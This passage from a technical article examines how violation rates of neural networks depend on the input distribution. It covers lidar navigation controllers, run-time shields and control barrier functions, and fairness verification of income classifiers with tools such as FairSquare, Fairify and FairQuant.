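In a made-up example, 70 percent of the scans with an obstacle close on the left come from straight walls, and the rest are spread evenly over the region.

| Network | Violation rate | Fails on wall scans | Fails on other scans | Failure probability in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 1% | 7.3% |
| B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1.2% |

A's violation rate is a quarter of B's, but in use A commits six times as many violations. For a lidar robot, density ratios differ by many orders of magnitude between scans of walls and random scans, so a fourfold difference in violation rates is little assurance that the ranking will hold in use.

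The ranking is certain only if every input that breaks the property for A also breaks it for B. A is then at least as safe as B under any distribution. Networks from different training runs will seldom meet this condition, since their heat maps differ so much. A quick safeguard is to run both networks on a few thousand recorded scans from the region and check that the ranking stays the same.

### Proving that the rate is zero

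A proof that no input in the box breaks the property also covers the wall scans, because they lie inside the box even though they have no volume. A million uniform samples without a violation would not rule out that the network steers into every wall it meets. For ACAS Xu, a proof adds only modest practical value to a sampled estimate near zero, but it adds much more when the sensors are dependent.

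ε-ProVe, which relies on sampling, labelled the whole region safe for one of the three navigation networks with 22 inputs, and Marzari and colleagues then confirmed this with VeriNet, a formal verifier. Corsi and colleagues also rerun some cases with an exact tool, because their approximate counter is unreliable when the adversarial rate is below about 1 percent.

Few networks pass verification when the properties cover the whole input space. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) evaluates more than 250 networks trained on each of two navigation tasks. None was safe on every input, though the best ones had no collisions in 100 trial runs.

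### Lists of violating boxes at run time

If a network fails on part of its input region, a second program can watch for those inputs while the robot runs. Corsi and colleagues proposed this for the arm in 2021. The arm takes about 0.01 seconds to move 2 degrees, and searching the whole list of violating boxes took less time than that at the low violation rates of their trained networks. At a violation rate of about 12 percent, the search took about 1.02 seconds. This is partly because the program searches the list from end to end. Repeated cutting produces the boxes, so a program could instead follow the cuts to the right box in a few dozen comparisons.

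An even simpler check works for a property about one decision. The program can read the network's output and block a left turn whenever the left reading is 0.07 or less, without a list, verification or a violation rate. A list is useful when the check is slow, or when the robot needs a warning before it reaches the violating input.

Slow checks are the subject of the shielding paper. A shield is a program that examines every action and replaces those that would break a set of logical rules. With 1,000 rules, a shield that was always on made the computation 31 to 40 times slower in Particle World, a simple navigation task, and overrode only 5 to 11 percent of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore switch it on only where the network might fail:

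1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that look safe and boxes that contain violations.
2. The verifier Marabou checks every box that looks safe, and any box with a counterexample moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering step merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones.
4. At run time, the shield works only when the current input lies in one of the merged boxes.

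Merging puts some safe inputs in the unsafe boxes, which wastes time but does not weaken the guarantee. The table gives the ranges over five networks for each task.

| Task | Time the shield is active | Slowdown, shield always on | Slowdown, shield only in listed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 28.6–44.5% | 31.1–40.0 times | 13.1–21.5 times |
| navigation without a map | 1.3–61.7% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

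For Particle World, the proof took Marabou one and a half to two and a quarter hours per network on a computing cluster. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proof for the other task, so the guarantee there is only statistical.

Active time measures how often a robot enters the listed boxes during use, which a violation rate cannot measure. On the navigation task, five networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet two were in their boxes more than half the time and three less than 4 percent of the time. Corsi and colleagues note that the size of the unsafe regions does not necessarily correlate with the number of interventions.

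Short lists of boxes are attractive for this purpose, but they must be complete. On a simulated lunar lander, RF-ProVe described three quarters of its target set with 42 boxes, where ε-ProVe needed 440. A guard that misses a quarter of the violating inputs works poorly. Listing the safe boxes and treating all other inputs as suspect avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) corrects the network's commands with a control barrier function. The function is positive in safe states, and a limit on how fast it may fall makes the robot slow down or turn before it reaches the edge of the safe set. The method lists violating boxes around states from past collisions. At each step, it looks for the smallest change to the commanded speeds that respects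 the limit. On a real Turtlebot3, the collision rate fell from 24.9 percent to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 percent.

The result is encouraging, but the evidence that the boxes caused it is weak. The barrier function depends mainly on the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, which would help even without a list, and the experiments don't include a version without one. As printed, the formula also increases the required safety distance as the robot moves away from a listed area, which is almost certainly unintended. The real-world figures are averages over ten runs. If each of the three tested networks drove ten runs, zero collisions in 30 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of almost 10 percent.

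A robot that has already reached a violating state may have no safe action left, so *VESPA* (2026) traces such states back in time before using them to adapt the controller. Its verifier records the actions that led to each set of unsafe states, and the method inverts the robot's motion one action at a time to compute the box of states at each earlier step. A few steps may be enough for a rule about avoiding collisions, but a rule about reaching a goal requires looking back much further, because the failure shows only at the end of the run and the mistake may have happened at any earlier step.

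## Networks on tabular records

The columns of a table depend on each other, as a robot's lidar readings do, because each row describes one person. Few 17-year-olds hold a doctorate, for example, and few 80-year-olds work 90 hours a week. Unlike sensor readings, most tabular inputs take only discrete values, so the property region has no volume in the ordinary sense and the violation rate has to be computed by counting.

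### Counting possible records

A loan application mixes numbers such as age, categories such as marital status, and yes/no fields. Developers usually give a category one input for each possible value, then set the input for the record's value to 1 and the rest to 0, which is called one-hot coding. Marital status with five possible values becomes five inputs, and "divorced" might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

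The point (0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5) lies in the same box but does not represent a person. Only 5 of the box's 32 corners are valid, and a uniform draw from the box has zero probability of landing on one of them. A tool that treats these inputs as continuous therefore measures the network's behaviour almost entirely on invalid inputs.

The sensible denominator for a violation rate is the number of possible records, which is the product of the numbers of values each field can take. The branch-and-bound algorithm of Boetius and colleagues splits the inputs accordingly, cutting age between whole numbers and marital status into "divorced" and "not divorced". It discards any box in which all five marital-status inputs are 0, because no possible record has that encoding.

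### MiniACSIncome

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark called MiniACSIncome to find the limits of their algorithm. It uses 102,621 records of working people from 2018 US census data. A network with ten neurons predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark has eight versions, each with one more variable than the last.

The property is demographic parity, which compares how often the network predicts a high income for women and for men:

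P(high income predicted | woman) / P(high income predicted | man) ≥ γ,

where γ is often 0.8. No single record can violate parity, so it has no violation rate. It needs a population model, meaning a probability distribution over records. Boetius and colleagues used a Bayesian network that they fitted to the census records.

| Variables | Variable added | Network inputs | Possible records | Time to a verdict | Verdict |
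|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sex | 2 | 2 | 16 s | unfair |
| 2 | class of work | 10 | 16 | 41 s | unfair |
| 3 | education | 34 | about 380 | 121 s | unfair |
| 4 | weekly hours | 35 | 38,000 | 219 s | unfair |
| 5 | marital status | 40 | 190,000 | 367 s | unfair |
| 6 | race | 49 | 1.7 million | 675 s | unfair |
| 7 | relationship within the household | 67 | 31 million | 1,314 s | unfair |
| 8 | age | 68 | 2.4 billion | none within an hour | open |

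The one-variable network predicts a high income for every man and for no woman, so its parity ratio is 0. Boetius and colleagues trained 20 four-variable networks of different sizes. All of them classified 74 or 75 percent of the test records correctly, but 18 failed parity and two passed, so accuracy did not indicate which ones would.

They also tried running the network on every possible record, which was faster than their algorithm with up to three variables and slower with four or more. Still, running all 2.4 billion records would take about 40 minutes at the speed Jia and Rinard reached with the larger of their ACAS Xu networks. For a network this small, the harder problem is deciding how much weight to give each record.

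### Who the possible people are

With all eight variables, the 102,621 people in the sample can account for at most 0.004 percent of the possible records. The rest include 17-year-olds with doctorates and 17-year-olds who are the parent of the head of their household. Uniform counting gives each of these records the same weight as the most common kind of applicant.

The distortion is visible in single columns. Hours per week run from 1 to 99, so a third of the possible records describe people who work 67 hours or more. The census has 24 education codes, 15 of them below a high school diploma, so 62 percent of the possible records describe people without a diploma. If the census office merged those 15 codes into one, the share would fall to 10 percent, though nobody's schooling would have changed. The choice of categories affects a count of records just as grid spacing affects a count over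 the ACAS Xu tables.

A network that failed for every person in the sample and on no other record would have a violation rate of at most 0.004 percent. The density-ratio bound does not help here, because even a record that occurs only once in the sample is about 23,000 times as common there as under uniform counting.

A smaller example has only two features, age group and education. The table gives an invented population of 1,000 applicants.

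| Age | No degree | Bachelor's or master's | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| 25–44 | 270 | 160 | 8 |
| 45–64 | 220 | 110 | 17 |
| 65 and over | 40 | 20 | 5 |

Suppose a network's decision must stay the same when only the applicant's sex changes. Network A violates this property for everyone under 65 with a doctorate. That is 3 of the 12 possible records, a violation rate of 25 percent. But these records describe only 25 of the 1,000 applicants, or 2.5 percent, so the uniform rate, which counts every possible record equally, is ten times the rate among the applicants.

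Network B breaks the property only for people aged 25 to 44 without a degree. Its violation rate is 8.3 percent, lower than network A's, but it breaks the property for 27 percent of the applicants. In use, B makes almost eleven times as many errors as A. The same kind of reversal can happen with lidar scans.

Anyone with a set of real records can estimate the population violation rate directly by running the network on each record twice, once with the sex changed, and counting how often the decision changes. With 102,621 records and a true rate of 2.5 percent, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points. If no decision changes, the rate among people like those in the sample is below 0.003 percent with 95 percent confidence, though the network may still treat some rare kind of person unequally every time.

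### The same classifiers under three populations

*FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool that takes a population model and a decision program and proves or refutes a fairness property for the pair. Like branch and bound, the tool adds up the probabilities of boxes, and it stops when both bounds on the parity ratio lie on the same side of the threshold.

Their introductory example is a rule that hires applicants who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five. The rule does not use ethnicity as an input. In the population model, college ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, and experience averages 10 years with a standard deviation of 5. Members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower.

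Under this rule, the calculated hiring rates are about 19 percent for the majority and 9 percent for the minority. The ratio is 0.48, far below the required 0.9. Without the line of the population model that shifts the ranks, both groups have a rate of 19 percent and the same rule is fair.

Albarghouthi and colleagues repair the rule by multiplying experience by five, and FairSquare then proves it fair. The repaired rule hires about 87 percent of the majority and 82 percent of the minority, a ratio of 0.95. Part of that improvement comes from the high hiring rates themselves, since any rule that hires nearly everyone will have a ratio near 1.

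For the main experiment, they trained decision trees, linear support vector machines (which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold) and tiny neural networks on the Adult dataset, a standard set of income records. They checked each program under three population models inferred from the same data:

- all features independent of each other;
- a Bayesian network that lets the features depend on each other;
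- the same Bayesian network with the rule that nobody has more years of education than years of life.

The property was a parity ratio above 0.85 between women and men, and each step of the computation had a time limit of 900 seconds.

| Programs | Independent features | Bayesian network | Bayesian network with age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| decision trees with 4, 16 and 44 conditions | fair | unfair | unfair |
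| support vector machines with 3 and 4 inputs | fair | unfair | unfair |
| support vector machine with 5 inputs | fair | unfair | no verdict |
| decision tree with 14 conditions | fair | fair | fair |
| two neural networks with 2 inputs | fair | fair | fair |
| adjusted versions of the 16-condition tree and the 4-input machine | fair | fair | fair |
| support vector machine with 6 inputs, neural network with 3 inputs | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

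The verdict flips for six of the 13 programs. (The article's text describes the 44-condition tree as unresolved under the plain Bayesian network, with a ratio between 0.70 and 0.88. Its table says unfair, and the reported total of 11 unfair results fits the table.)

None of the decision trees reads a person's sex. When features are independent, the other columns have the same distribution for women and men, so any program that ignores sex has a ratio of exactly 1. Uniform counting over possible records also makes the features independent, so it cannot detect a program that disadvantages women through hours worked or type of job, which is probably more common than using sex directly.

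The neural networks in the table have one hidden layer with one or two neurons. Boetius and colleagues reran them with their faster algorithm and settled the open case by showing that the three-input network is fair under all three probability models. They then noticed that these models give some probability to negative ages. After they restricted the distributions to realistic ranges, the network was still fair with independent features but unfair under both Bayesian networks.

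### The case for counting every possible person

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions. Verifiers usually check a narrow version, in which two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race must get the same decision. This is a property in the usual sense, so it has a violation rate.

There is a serious argument for uniform counting here. A 22-year-old widow with a doctorate is entitled to the decision a man with an otherwise identical record would get, however few people share her description. A rate weighted by population gives the least weight to the smallest groups, which are often the ones that anti-discrimination rules are meant to protect.

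Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, an earlier version of the FairSquare work, write individual fairness as a probability:

P(same decision | two similar people) > 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, a program could decide unequally in every pair involving a group that makes up 0.4 percent of the population and still pass, because those pairs would be less than 1 percent of the total. Counting records instead of pairs would not hide this group unless it also had few records.

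Uniform counting is also practical because it needs no data about applicants and its result does not change when the applicant population changes. Two auditors who agree on the categories will get the same number.

The argument from equal claims gives the uniform rate less support than it seems to. People hold the claims, and the population rate counts each person once, whereas uniform counting gives a record that nobody has as much weight as one that ten thousand applicants share. If every possible person has a claim to equal treatment, even one violation is a wrong, and the right demand is a proof that there are none. The uniform rate measures how much work is left before such a proof, but a network with a rate of 3 percent is not half as unjust as one with a rate of 6 percent.

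Some records in the property region describe people who cannot exist, and these should not count toward the violation rate. For example, nobody aged 17 is the parent of the head of their household, so no one could bring a claim based on that record. An auditor can remove such records before computing the rate, with rules such as requiring that years of education not exceed age. A 17-year-old with a doctorate is harder to exclude because such a person may exist.

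Boetius and colleagues point out that a developer can satisfy the property trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the network. FairSquare's decision trees never read sex, so their violation rate is zero under any weighting, but three of them still fail parity when the inputs are drawn from a Bayesian network.

A classifier can also pass parity but break individual fairness. Albarghouthi and colleagues adjusted the 16-condition tree to overturn a low-salary decision for a woman 15 percent of the time. The adjusted tree passes parity under all three models but is three points less accurate. It breaks individual fairness on every low-rated record, because a man and a woman with the same such record now get different results 15 percent of the time.

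### Fairify and FairQuant

Two tools check individual fairness over the whole input space. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) divides the space into parts, removes the neurons that do not matter within each part, and passes the remaining network to a solver. For each part, the solver returns either a certificate of fairness or a counterexample, which is a pair of people who should get the same decision but do not. Biswas tested the tool on 25 networks from four sources.

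The share of certified parts is a rough measure, because one counterexample refutes a whole part even if every other record in it gets equal treatment. *FairQuant* (2024) is finer because it reports the percentage of inputs it has certified as fair and the percentage it has shown to be unfair, with any remainder undecided. On many networks trained on four standard fairness datasets, it was more accurate and scaled better than earlier tools.

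These percentages are shares of the input domain, so they describe possible people rather than actual applicants. In the two-feature example, a perfect tool of this kind would certify 75 percent of the records for network A and 92 percent for network B, but 97.5 percent of applicants receive equal treatment from A and 73 percent from B. A developer who wants the share of applicants can add up the probabilities of the certified boxes under a population model, as FairSquare does with its boxes. Reporting both figures takes almost no extra work.

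When a protected attribute has more than two values, the violation rate also depends on whether one counts applicants or pairs of values. Suppose a network rejects every applicant with one particular race code, out of the nine in the census data, and accepts everyone else regardless of the other columns. Some change of race would change the decision for every applicant, so the rate per applicant is 100 percent. Only 8 of the 36 pairs of race codes get unequal decisions, so the rate per pair is 22 percent. Both figures are reasonable, and a report has to make clear which one it gives.

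### When the population model is wrong

Building a population model involves many small arbitrary choices in place of one large one. Boetius and colleagues fitted the MiniACSIncome model carefully, and its individual columns and the correlations between them match the census data reasonably well. But to keep the tables small, they merged ages into three groups wherever another variable depends on age. In the model, a 17-year-old is therefore as likely to be married as a 34-year-old.

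The description also gives an example distribution of education, which depends on sex and race. If nothing else in the model links education to age, 17-year-olds in the model hold doctorates as often as 50-year-olds of the same sex and race. Uniform counting looks absurd because it makes the same mistake, but on far more records.

Population models also go out of date. The Adult dataset has been public since 1996, so FairSquare's population models already described people of the 1990s when the article was published in 2017. By then, the $50,000 that marks a high income in the data had lost much of its value. A proof that a classifier is fair under such a model is still correct, but it doesn't establish that the classifier is fair for the current population.

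Even a current census may also describe the wrong population, because a bank needs the distribution of its own applicants, who are not a random sample of workers. That distribution can depend on the network, since people who expect a refusal may stop applying. In the two-feature example, if the number of doctorate holders under 65 doubled from 25 to 50 per 1,000 applicants, network A's failure rate would double to about 5 percent. Its uniform rate would stay at 25 percent because the uniform distribution does not depend on who applies.

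Boetius and colleagues fitted their benchmark's population model to the data that trained the network, but they warn against doing this. They want domain experts to build the model, and suggest that an auditor could also design it adversarially, looking for a plausible population under which the network is unfair. A company that picks its own model has an incentive to choose one under which its network passes. This would be easy with FairSquare's model of independent features, under which every program that ignores sex passes.
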